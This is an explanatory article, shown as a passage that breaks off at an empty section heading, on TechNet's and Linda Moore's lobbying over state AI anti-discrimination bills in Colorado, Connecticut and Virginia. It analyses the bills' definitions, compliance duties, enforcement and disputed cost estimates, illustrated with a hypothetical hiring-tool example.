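# Linda Moore and TechNet's lobbying on Colorado's AI Act and similar bills in Connecticut and Virginia

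## TechNet, Linda Moore and the bills they opposed

TechNet is a trade association of US technology companies, and Linda Moore is its president and chief executive. From 2024 to 2026, TechNet lobbied to narrow, delay or stop state bills on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The main bills were Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024; Connecticut's SB 2, which legislators considered in 2024 and again in 2025; and Virginia's HB 2094 of 2025. In 2026, before Colorado's law took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with a narrower act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*.

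### The association and its state offices

TechNet reported having over 90 member companies with 4.5 million employees in its *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024), slides for Colorado legislators dated October 21. Its members include startups, venture capital firms and large technology companies. Albergotti (2024) named OpenAI, Sequoia and Apple in *As states take on AI, tech's top lobbyist fights back*, an interview with Moore for the news site Semafor. The Colorado slides showcase AI work by Google, Meta, Amazon, Intuit, DoorDash and Mastercard. The bills could have applied to a company like Amazon both as a builder of AI systems and as an employer that might use them.

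TechNet falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. AssociationExecs' directory entry *TechNet* gives its 2024 revenue as $15.75 million and its expenses as $15.73 million, and lists membership dues and "supplemental dues" first among its sources of income.

Much of the lobbying happens in state capitals. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, eight regional executive directors and a deputy work from cities including Denver, Boston, Austin and Sacramento, with help from contract lobbyists in the most important states. They meet legislators, write letters, testify at hearings and run "lobby days" on which member companies argue their own case. TechNet also has political action committees that raise money for state and federal candidates. Staff argue for positions the members have endorsed, so a regional director's testimony expresses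 the association's view, though not necessarily in Moore's words.

Moore told Albergotti that this was the only 50-state programme in the tech industry, but TechNet is not the only tech industry group that lobbies states. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) shows that the Chamber of Progress's director for the north-eastern states testified against Connecticut's 2025 bill.

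By October 2024, TechNet had worked on 761 bills that year in 45 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., and had tracked another 2,240. Of these roughly 3,000 bills, 465 dealt with AI, up 588% from 2023, which implies about 68 AI bills that year. The 465 includes bills that were only tracked, so it is not a count of AI bills that TechNet lobbied for or against.

TechNet also advertises that its position prevailed 87% of the time on 808 bills in 2025. An earlier version of TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* gives the same percentage for 2024, on 775 bills. Neither version defines "prevailed". Most bills in most legislatures fail regardless of who opposes them, so an association that opposes many bills can reach a high success rate without having changed many outcomes.

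### What Moore has said

Moore has run TechNet since 2014. Her official TechNet biography, *Linda Moore*, credits her with setting up the 50-state programme and says she previously worked in the White House, on Capitol Hill and on five presidential campaigns. According to an older TechNet biography, *President and CEO*, her background is in moderate Democratic politics; she was once field director of the Democratic Leadership Council, a centrist group.

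Moore's fullest remarks on Colorado and Connecticut come from the Albergotti interview, published in May 2024. Asked whether the Connecticut bill was a relatively good one, she answered, "It has a lot of merit to it." She called its sponsor, State Senator James Maroney, thoughtful and effective, and noted his influence on the Colorado bill. But she said governors were wary of going first with the most far-reaching AI policy in the country, and startups were wary of staying in a state that burdened them. She thought a large company could probably handle the reporting and scrutiny requirements, but "for a small company, it would drive them out of business". She offered no figures for this. The interview did not cover Virginia, whose legislature passed HB 2094 nine months later.

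Christopher Gilrein, TechNet's director for the Northeast, told Connecticut legislators that the regulatory sections of the 2024 bill were "far more extensive" than a state task force had recommended, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA). In Colorado, TechNet was one of sixteen groups that signed a joint letter to Polis's administration, which the American Financial Services Association published (AFSA, 2024). The coalition, which included groups representing hospitals, advertisers and payment companies, hoped to work on amendments "to significantly improve" SB 24-205.

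Moore's own public statements mostly make the more general argument that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate AI. TechNet wants federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject, to avoid what the industry calls a "patchwork" of differing state rules that a company operating nationally must meet at once. TechNet's *AI EoY Priorities Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024) asked for "full federal preemption" and argued that a patchwork hurts small businesses most, because they lack lawyers and compliance staff. In a 2025 TechNet statement, Moore applauded two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, for agreeing on a pause in state legislation on AI model development. When President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, she said in a TechNet statement that more than 1,000 state bills had created a "maze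 of conflicting and unworkable requirements". In a 2026 TechNet release, she welcomed a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law on similar grounds.

The figure of 1,000 counts bills that legislators introduced, but a company has to comply only with those that become law. Many of these bills have nothing to do with hiring or lending. Moore told Albergotti that a lot of the 420 or so AI bills TechNet was then tracking dealt with government use of AI or set up study committees, and that she supported action on deepfakes and sexually explicit material. In 2024, a bank or an employer faced only one enacted law of the Colorado type and a few bills that resembled it.

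### The model behind the bills

The bills were similar by design. According to Byte Back (2024), a law blog, legislators from nearly thirty states began meeting in the summer of 2023, partly to make rules in different states compatible. Maroney led the working group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, facilitated it. Maroney and Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, then drafted their bills in parallel, and the bill Rodriguez filed in April 2024 largely tracked the then-current text of Connecticut's. So the sponsors were also worried about a patchwork of state laws, and they tried to avoid one by passing much the same law in each state.

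That law depends on three linked definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the enacted text of SB 24-205. A *consequential decision* is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A *high-risk AI system* is one that makes such a decision or is a *substantial factor* in making it. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. This includes any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone uses as "a basis" for the decision. TechNet later asked Colorado to amend these definitions.

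The duties then fall on companies that build or substantially modify an AI system (*developers*) and companies that use a high-risk one (*deployers*). Both must guard against *algorithmic discrimination*, which the act defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing discrimination law.

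### A hiring tool under Colorado's law

Suppose a software firm with 30 staff sells a tool that scores job applications, and a Denver employer with 400 staff buys it. Five hundred people apply for a job. The tool ranks them, and a recruiter interviews the top twenty.

The tool is still high-risk even though a person picks the interviewees. Its score helps the recruiter choose and can change who gets through, and the choice concerns an employment opportunity. The software firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer. National Law Review expected that employers would almost certainly count as deployers, particularly in hiring.

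From February 1, 2026, the software firm would have had a *duty of care*, which required it to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For example, if the firm had trained the tool on the records of past hires, most of them under 40, it could not have ignored the foreseeable risk that the tool might mark down older applicants.

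The Colorado General Assembly spelled out the paperwork that went with this duty. The firm would have had to give the employer:

- a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- high-level summaries of the training data, and the tool's known limitations;
- an account of how the firm had tested the tool for performance and for discrimination, and what it had done to reduce the risks;
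- instructions for using and monitoring the tool, with whatever else the employer needed for its own assessment.

The firm would have had to post a summary on its website of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that the tool had probably discriminated, or if the employer sent the firm a credible report that the tool had done so, the firm would have had at most 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. It could have left trade secrets out of all these disclosures.

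**The employer** owed the same reasonable care and needed a *risk management programme*, a written policy with named processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The programme had to be reasonable given the employer's size and a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One programme could cover several tools.

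The employer or a contractor also had to complete an *impact assessment*, a documented review of the tool's purpose, data, performance, risks and safeguards. They had to repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. An assessment done for another law would count if it was reasonably similar. Separately, the employer had to check each year that the tool was not discriminating, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems and the information it collected.

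The law also required the employer to tell all five hundred applicants, before the decision, that an AI system would play a substantial part in it, and to describe the system in plain language. Each of the 480 people whom the recruiter turned down was entitled to an explanation of the main reasons, how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. An applicant could correct wrong data, such as a missing degree, and could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The employer, too, had 90 days to notify the attorney general if it discovered that the tool had discriminated.

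A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website summary if it used the tool as intended, did not train it on its own data and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. It still had to give notice, explain its decisions and offer an appeal. The act had no equivalent exemption for small developers. Moore's remark about small companies therefore fits the 30-person software firm in this example much better than a 30-person business that buys the tool.

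Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with a fine of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If none of the 480 rejected applicants had received an explanation, and a court treated each case as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $9.6 million.

Two provisions softened this. If a company had met the act's requirements, there was a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general had to prove otherwise. A company also had a defence, which it had to prove, if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or a comparable one. This defence is weaker than a *right to cure*, which gives a company time to fix an alleged violation before anyone can penalise it.

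The act gave rejected applicants no *private right of action*, so they could not sue under it. They could still bring any claims they had under other laws, and the presumption and the defence would not have helped the company in those cases.

### How Connecticut and Virginia departed from it

The committee draft of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined discrimination more broadly than Colorado's final text. In Connecticut's draft, it was enough that a tool "materially increases the risk" of *unjustified* differential treatment, whereas Colorado required an unlawful result. Connecticut's 2025 bill kept the core duties and added rules for general-purpose AI models, a third regulated role called the "integrator", a regulatory sandbox for testing products, and a state AI academy. In the General Assembly's hearing record, Tatiana Rice of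 the Future of Privacy Forum testified that the 2025 bill was "significantly more expansive" than the version the state Senate had passed a year earlier, while David Deroches of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained that it protected consumers less and required less public disclosure than the 2024 bill. Both can be right, since a bill can cover more technologies while imposing fewer obligations on companies.

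Virginia's bill, HB 2094, was narrower than Colorado's act. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) explained that it covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously" make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. The AI output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, while Colorado's text required only "a basis". The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a wilful one. The Denver recruiter who interviews the top twenty based on the ranking alone might well have come under Virginia's test too. A recruiter who read all five hundred applications and used the score as one consideration among several probably would not have, in which case the employer would have owed its applicants nothing under the bill.

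## The dispute over what the laws should cover

TechNet tried to narrow Colorado's act mainly by rewriting its definitions, because these determine which tools and companies the duties apply to. It made its case to the state's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which began meeting in August 2024 to recommend changes. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists TechNet's Ruthie Barko as a member, along with two leading advocates of broad coverage, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports.

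In its slides of October 21, 2024, TechNet responded to a June letter from Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor. They had already listed areas for improvement, the first of which was to limit the act to "the most high-risk systems". TechNet asked for changes to "high-risk AI system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" but proposed no wording in the slides. It was still studying other terms.

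The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed the wording on December 20 in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a draft they said could still change. The table compares the draft with the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024).

| Term | Act as passed | Change sought |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on listed grounds | Use that results in "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws" |
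| Consequential decision | Includes decisions on "an education opportunity", "an employment opportunity" and "housing" | Admission or enrolment; hiring, promotion, termination or pay; buying or renting a primary residence |
| High-risk AI system | Makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it; exempts narrow procedural tasks and some pattern detection | Also exempt tools that improve finished human work or do "a preparatory task" for an assessment |
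| Substantial factor | Assists in the decision and can alter the outcome; includes any output used as "a basis" for it | A clearer definition, with the wording still under review |
| Developer | Builds or substantially modifies any AI system | Only a high-risk system "to be used in the state" |
| Deployer | Does business in Colorado and uses a high-risk system | Uses it "in the state" |
| Intentional and substantial modification | A deliberate change that creates "any new reasonably foreseeable risk" of algorithmic discrimination | A deliberate change that "materially increases the known risk" |

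The groups argued that several of the act's terms were vague or too broad and left businesses unsure whether it applied to them. Other trade associations added that the act would cover tools that pose little risk. If both points are right, the act should cover less. Consumer and labour groups disputed both points and the conclusion.

### Whether the terms were vague

The three groups called "unlawful differential treatment or impact" a potentially vague phrase and wanted to replace it with a violation of existing law. The change would have a limited effect because the enacted phrase already contains "unlawful". It would matter mainly for characteristics that the act protects but other discrimination statutes might not, such as limited proficiency in English. If a hiring tool marked down applicants for imperfect English, the attorney general could at least try to rely on the act's list of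 protected characteristics. Under the proposed wording, he would have to identify another law that the employer had broken.

In April 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) also criticized the term "algorithmic discrimination," telling Colorado senators that it was a new legal term whose definition and exceptions did not match existing civil rights law. CDT did not think a duty of reasonable care was enough, because civil rights law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not a company took care to avoid it. The industry groups, by contrast, wanted to use existing law's definition of discrimination while keeping the duty of care. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force concluded that agreement on the definition might depend on first settling what companies had to do to prevent discrimination.

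The definition of "intentional and substantial modification" determines when a company that customises someone else's tool becomes a developer, and when a deployer must redo its impact assessment. The industry groups considered "known" risks more definite than "reasonably foreseeable" ones. Suppose the Denver employer retrains its hiring tool on the records of its own staff, nearly all of them under 40, without testing it. The risk to older applicants is foreseeable, but the employer could say it did not know about it. A standard based on known risks therefore gives a company a reason not to test its tools.

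The groups had a point about certainty, since a company cannot be sure what a court will later call foreseeable. Their wording was also broader than the act's in one respect, because it would have covered a change that made an existing risk materially worse, while the act required a new risk.

Their complaint about the definition of "developer" was a fair criticism of the drafting. The definition covered a company that built any AI system, although most of a developer's duties concerned high-risk systems. Adding "high-risk" would have taken little protection away from consumers, except perhaps under the requirement that companies tell people they were dealing with an AI system. That requirement was not limited to high-risk systems.

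The phrase "in the state" is harder to defend as a clarification. If a company with offices in Denver and Dallas has its Dallas staff use an AI tool to score a Denver applicant, it is unclear whether the company is using the tool in Colorado. The act as passed avoided this question by protecting Colorado residents from any deployer doing business in the state.

### Whether the act caught low-risk tools

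The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2024), whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, told Colorado senators that everyday uses of AI include organising files, filling in forms for a person to check, and forecasting supply problems. Few such tools would have been high-risk under the act, since they rarely help decide whether someone gets a job or a loan. The act also excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and cybersecurity tools, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

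Narrowing "consequential decision" would have removed more from the act. If employment covered only hiring, promotion, termination and pay, a tool that assigns shifts or picks staff for training would probably fall outside the act unless it affected someone's pay. A tool that selects current students for an honours course would probably fall outside it too if education covered only admission and enrolment. These decisions can matter a good deal to the people concerned, but "an employment opportunity" could mean anything from a promotion to a place at a conference, and an employer could reasonably ask which opportunities count. The task force thought a compromise was achievable, provided the new wording still covered uses with a significant effect on consumers and workers.

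In April, BSA had asked legislators to narrow the bill further, so that it covered only decisions on eligibility. The bill would still have covered a bank's tool that refused a loan, but not one that approved the loan at 14% interest instead of 8%. The legislature kept "cost or terms" in the final text.

The most important change the industry groups wanted was to the act's two lists of exemptions from "high-risk AI system". Technologies such as spreadsheets are exempt only while they are not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Tools *intended* for a narrow procedural task are exempt without that condition. The groups wanted to add "other internal business operations tools" to the conditional list, which would have changed little, but they also wanted to add preparatory tasks to the unconditional list.

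Consider three tools that the Denver employer might use on its five hundred applications:

- **A tool that deletes duplicate applications.** This is a narrow procedural task, so the tool is exempt under either wording.
- **A tool that copies each applicant's years of experience into a spreadsheet.** A mistake could cost someone an interview, so the output may be a substantial factor. But copying data may also be a narrow procedural task. The act leaves real doubt, and the proposed exemption would remove it.
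- **A tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance before a recruiter reads every application.** The act almost certainly covers this, because the ranking is a prediction that can alter the outcome. Under the proposed wording, the employer could argue that ranking is only preparation for the recruiter's assessment.

The employer could make the same argument if the recruiter read only the top twenty applications, even though the other 480 applicants would have been rejected without anyone reading theirs. So an exemption broad enough to cover the spreadsheet could also cover the kind of tool the act was written to regulate.

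### Whether a human reviewer should take a tool out of the law

The term "substantial factor" had the greatest effect on the act's reach, and the two sides disagreed about it most. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, slides that Champoux (2024) presented for TechNet and its two partners, listed the term both as a key proposal and as one that needed further review.

Legislators had already moved the wording towards the consumer groups' position once. In April 2024, the bill covered only systems that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. CDT objected that a vendor could avoid the law by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and that a deployer could avoid it by having a person rubber-stamp the results. It asked legislators to cover any use of AI that could alter the outcome. The act they passed in May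 covered such uses and dropped the marketing test.

Thirteen organisations, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, defended that breadth in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They argued that people often do not know a company has used AI to judge them, and that companies have reasons to hide this. Under a narrower test, such as one requiring the AI output to be the "controlling factor", an employer could decide for itself that its tool was only one consideration among many. It would then have no duty to disclose the tool, so applicants and regulators would not know there was anything to challenge.

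The coalition's evidence was New York City's law on AI in hiring, which applies only to tools that effectively replace or dominate human judgement. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society found that few companies were publishing the audits or notices the law requires. This supports the coalition's argument, but it does not show how much of the problem was due to the law's definition, since the coalition also blamed weak enforcement. Some of the employers that published nothing may have been properly exempt, but outsiders could not tell which, and this was the coalition's main complaint.

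The same dispute arose in Connecticut in 2025. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, wanted a system to count as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's hearing record. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, argued that a decision made by AI alone carries a different level of risk from a human decision made with AI's help. Consumer Reports (2025) replied that people tend to defer to automated recommendations, even when they suspect the system is malfunctioning. The ACLU of Connecticut and its allies wanted a broader definition, so that a company could not avoid the law's requirements by assigning someone to approve whatever the system produced.

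AdvaMed's distinction is sensible, because a recruiter who reads every application can catch a bad score. But the protection depends on how carefully the recruiter reads, and an exemption for any human review applies regardless of that care.

Another way to narrow the law was to define its scope by a system's intended purpose. BSA (2024) sent Colorado's task force its own redline in December, which tied "high-risk" to that purpose. The Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB2 File No. 603* (2025) similarly covered a system "intended, when deployed," to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. This wording protects the maker of a general chatbot from being liable just because a recruiter pastes résumés into it. It is less clear whether it covers the recruiter's employer, which did intend that use. Colorado's wording covered the employer because it depended on what the system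 did in use.

The task force recorded firm disagreement on "substantial factor" in February 2025 and made no recommendation. The consumer coalition had warned that it would push for broader definitions if industry reopened the existing ones. It cited California's, which covers scores and recommendations that "assist or replace" human discretion, as an example.

### Small firms that buy software

The June letter also proposed focusing on developers rather than on "smaller companies that may deploy AI within third-party software". A property manager with twelve staff whose rental software scores prospective tenants, for example, is a deployer under the act, even if nobody there thinks of the software as AI. The exemption for small deployers could relieve the company of much of the paperwork, but not of its duties to applicants.

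TechNet did not endorse the governor's idea in its slides. It said only that it had questions about how the act applied, "though not in this exact approach", and that it was considering better qualifying requirements for deployers. Many of TechNet's members build software, and they would have carried more of the burden if the law had shifted it from customers to developers. In Connecticut, Workday, which sells software for managing staff, objected to exemptions that would leave all responsibility with developers. It wanted the bill to state that deployers must meet their own legal obligations.

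The consumer coalition thought the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees was already too generous. It said the threshold was far higher than in other civil rights, labour and consumer protection laws, and that a small firm should not qualify if it used AI on large numbers of people. Headcount is a poor guide to harm because the property manager might screen 3,000 tenants a year, while a factory with 60 workers hires five people. The task force found firm disagreement on this exemption too.

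### Divisions within the industry

At the October 2024 hearing where TechNet presented its slides, representatives of Google, Microsoft and IBM supported the Colorado law and suggested changes, while smaller local technology companies were much more hostile, according to Summit Daily's *Google, Microsoft seem OK with Colorado's controversial AI law* (2024). TechNet's request for narrower definitions therefore did not simply reflect the views of the largest companies, some of which seemed willing to accept the law.

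In Connecticut, Workday supported the 2025 bill's framework, including the duty of care and the presumption that a company that followed the rules had met that duty. It mainly objected to the definition of "substantial factor", which it said would unintentionally include some low-risk tools. (The hearing record attributes several of Workday's requests to the consulting firm Accenture, apparently by mistake, since Accenture testified separately and took no position on the bill.) BSA also supported risk management programmes and impact assessments, and asked for refinements to the definitions.

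Workday had a particular reason to like the framework. Colorado's bill drew on Connecticut's 2024 bill, and CDT told Colorado senators that key parts of the Connecticut bill matched Workday's model legislation almost word for word. A company that already runs the required checks can gain from a law that makes its competitors run them too. Even so, Workday's support is evidence against the view that the definitions were too vague for any developer to work with.

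TechNet's recorded objections in Connecticut were mostly about issues other than the bill's scope. At a hearing on SB 2, TechNet's Christopher Gilrein warned against "overburdening a nascent industry" and against forcing companies to disclose proprietary information, according to MLex.

### Virginia's narrower definitions

Virginia's HB 2094 nearly tested whether tighter definitions would satisfy the industry. The bill applied only when AI output was the "principal basis" for a decision, so it probably would not have covered a tool that ranks applications for a recruiter who then reads them all.

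Industry groups still asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the Virginia bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the Colorado coalition letter, considered the bill weak. Virginia's legislators had given up much of the coverage that consumer groups wanted without winning the industry's support. The groups that sought the veto cannot have objected only to vague definitions, because a company whose tools clearly fell within the bill would still have had to pay for compliance and face penalties for mistakes.

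## The dispute over compliance costs and enforcement

TechNet also objected to the duties themselves, which companies would have faced even if the law had defined their tools clearly. It raised these objections in its October 2024 slides for Colorado's task force, and Champoux turned them into specific requests in December slides on behalf of TechNet and its two partners. Both sets of slides include few reasons for the objections, but other business groups gave more, especially in Connecticut.

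### Reports to the attorney general

Under Colorado's act, the attorney general could ask a company for its impact assessments and other records to check that it was complying. TechNet and its partners wanted to require that he first have reasonable cause to investigate a violation. In their June letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had already suggested replacing "proactive disclosure" with investigations after the fact. TechNet was open to this because, it said, proactive disclosures "cannot fully account for" the contexts in which companies use high-risk systems.

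According to the Connecticut General Assembly's hearing record, Workday objected to a rule that developers disclose the results of their customers' ongoing testing, because developers often cannot see a customer's data once the system is in use. That is a fair objection to one requirement, but the Denver employer could still hand over its own test results, which would be the best evidence that its hiring tool marked down older applicants. If the attorney general needs reasonable cause to see those results, he will usually have to wait for a complaint from someone who has noticed a problem.

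A later draft of Connecticut's 2025 bill came close to what TechNet wanted in Colorado. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), the draft would have required deployers to give the attorney general their assessments and records only if these were relevant to an investigation.

TechNet and its partners also wanted to remove the duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination within 90 days, which they called a "problematic mandatory self-reporting requirement". The best argument for removing it is probably that a company that tests carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't test. The sponsors of Connecticut's bill tried to address this by not penalising a company that reported a problem and promptly fixed it. Deroches, the freedom of information advocate, thought Connecticut's reporting duty was too weak because it applied only if a problem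 affected at least 1,000 customers. A problem that affected all 480 of the Denver employer's rejected applicants would have fallen below that threshold.

### The right to appeal

TechNet called the consumer's right to appeal "untenable in its current form" and had already asked legislators to remove it. The June letter suggested treating it as a right to complain to the attorney general, and the December proposals included that idea.

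This would have been a much weaker right. If the Denver tool misread a date and missed ten years of an applicant's experience, a human reviewer hearing her appeal could put her back on the interview list that week. The attorney general would choose which complaints to pursue and might fine the employer long after it had filled the job.

TechNet did not explain what made appeals untenable, but the likely problem is the number of appeals. If one in ten of the 480 rejected applicants appealed and each review took fifteen minutes, a recruiter would spend twelve hours on reviews. At the same rate, a national retailer that rejects 100,000 applicants a year would need 2,500 hours of review, more than one full-time job. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* lists the cost of human review among the concerns about Connecticut's 2025 bill.

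The American Staffing Association told Connecticut legislators that it was "impossible" to notify everyone whose résumé an automated system had screened out. This may be true of an agency that searches a database of people who never applied for the job, but an employer that takes applications online already has an address for everyone it rejects.

### Cure periods and private lawsuits

TechNet wanted Colorado to restore companies' right to cure violations. The act's defence covered only violations a company had found itself. Connecticut's 2024 bill had a compromise. According to CBIA, the attorney general had to give companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation during the first year, and after that he could decide case by case whether to allow time for a fix.

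A cure period is more reasonable for some violations than for others. If the employer forgot to send 480 explanations, it can send them within 60 days and the applicants lose little. If its tool marked down older applicants, the employer can fix the tool, but by then someone else has the job. Consumer Reports asked Connecticut to drop its cure provision. A cure period that covered only missing paperwork would have protected companies from penalties for honest mistakes without excusing discrimination.

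TechNet also asked Colorado to remove a "backdoor PRA" (private right of action) but did not say which provision it meant. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) explains that the act made each violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. People can sue over other deceptive practices under that statute, so TechNet may have feared that a court would let them sue over violations of the AI act too. If so, legislators could have fixed the problem with clearer wording, since they had meant only the state to enforce the act. In Connecticut, Consumer Reports and the teachers' union AFT wanted an explicit private right of action. With one, enforcement would not have depended on the attorney general's priorities.

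### Trade secrets

In Connecticut, Gilrein also objected to disclosing proprietary information in reports for the public. In February 2025, he testified for TechNet that some of these reports would give consumers little information while creating burdens and trade secret concerns for companies, according to *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes* (Miller, 2025). In Colorado, the main worry was training data. Samuel Jay of Metropolitan State University of Denver said developers feared losing a market advantage if they had to share information about it, according to Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*.

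Colorado's act already limited disclosures to high-level summaries and exempted trade secrets, but TechNet and its partners wanted stronger protection. Deroches, by contrast, doubted that many trade secret claims were legitimate and warned against a broad exemption in Connecticut's bill. If a vendor claims trade secret protection for the factors its hiring tool scores, the employer may be unable to tell a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision.

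### The patchwork

TechNet told Colorado's task force that the act's definitions should match those of other states and of national frameworks, and that a delay was "prudent" in the meantime. In Connecticut in 2024, Gilrein recommended holding SB 2's regulatory sections until the next session. He argued that federal agencies were already working on the same issues under the White House's executive order on AI, and that the state might otherwise adopt standards inconsistent with national ones.

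President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. At the hearing the next month, the president of the Connecticut Senate, Martin Looney, warned that "the window is closing on us", and supporters of the bill argued that the new administration did not intend to regulate AI. Gilrein now put more weight on existing law. He warned about burdens on a "nascent industry" and wanted to "leverage existing laws and frameworks" instead of adding another layer of rules.

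The patchwork argument is awkward for opponents of these bills because the sponsors wrote them to resemble each other. If each state waits for the others, none will have matching laws. Daniel O'Keefe, Connecticut's economic development commissioner, feared that his state would become "the only state in the region that resists" innovation. He was worried about acting alone, a concern that would apply even if no other state had a conflicting law.

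Companies could also reuse some of their work. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that a business operating nationally is effectively bound by the strictest state law. If that is right, the business can build one programme around that law. Colorado would also have accepted a reasonably similar impact assessment done for another state. The argument about compliance costs is stronger against features that other states lacked, such as the "integrator" role in Connecticut's 2025 bill.

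### What companies would have paid

TechNet gave no cost figure of its own in the Colorado slides, the joint proposals or Gilrein's reported testimony. In a February 2025 letter asking Governor Youngkin to veto Virginia's bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody had properly analysed how the bill would affect smaller businesses (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Other groups published estimates.

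Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress told Connecticut legislators that complying with SB 2 would cost about $224 million. She explained how she reached her estimate, but the committee's summary gives only the total, not the number of companies or the cost for each. In Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), her organisation's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, put the cost of Virginia's bill at $290 million, plus further costs at each model update. The National Law Review reported an industry estimate of nearly $30 million for the same bill. The smaller figure is for AI developers and the larger one is for "AI stakeholders", so they may cover different companies.

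California's economists used a method that is easier to check. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, they estimated that a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules would take each company 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, the average of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per company. The total ranged from $89 million to about $354 million, depending on how many of 52,326 businesses had to do an assessment.

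At that price, $224 million would pay for assessments at about 33,000 companies. Connecticut's bill also required notices, explanations and appeals, so the cost per company could have been higher and the number of companies smaller. Legislators would have needed to know both the cost per company and the number of companies to judge the estimate.

The largest estimate for Colorado came from the Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group. In its paper *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) projected that the act would reduce employment by about 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. They modeled the effect of an assumed 1% rise in production costs in six industries, including finance, health care and housing, and did not measure the cost of compliance.

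They called 1% "highly conservative", but 1% of Colorado's health care payroll alone is $198 million a year, based on their employment and wage figures, which imply a payroll of about $19.8 billion. That is about twice their upper estimate of the act's direct human resources costs for all employers in the state combined, which was $99.4 million.

The second estimate is more useful, though it also starts from a guess that spending on HR technology would rise by 5% to 10%. At 10%, the cited averages imply about $24 per employee, or $9,400 a year for the Denver employer with 400 staff, which it could probably afford. None of these estimates isolates the cost to the 30-person software firm that sells the tool, the kind of company Moore said the rules could drive out of business.

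Crenshaw and Richards then said the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, and calculated that the same decline nationally could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. But Young and colleagues had taken the 1% from a Florida study, which they described as based solely on an assumption. The national figure is therefore an estimate of the effect of a 1% decline, not evidence that the law would cause one.

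On the other side, Matthew Wallace, who runs the small Connecticut software firm VRSim, testified that SB 2 kept additional costs low because it limited testing to bias. He already budgeted for AI testing when developing products. His testimony is useful because he pays such costs, but it reflects one firm's experience and he gave no figure. He also hoped small businesses would benefit from the AI institute the bill would create. Other small-business representatives, including the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce, wanted an exemption because of the cost.

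All these figures exclude losses to people misjudged by a faulty system. A coalition letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued that "unproven" tools were already harming Connecticut residents by affecting their jobs, rents, insurance claims and interest rates. If a biased tool raised the interest rate on a five-year, $20,000 loan from 8% to 14%, the borrower would pay about $3,600 more. Two such borrowers would together lose more than the cost of a California-style assessment. Nobody in this debate showed how many such errors the assessments would prevent, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the laws were worth their cost.

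### What the states would have paid

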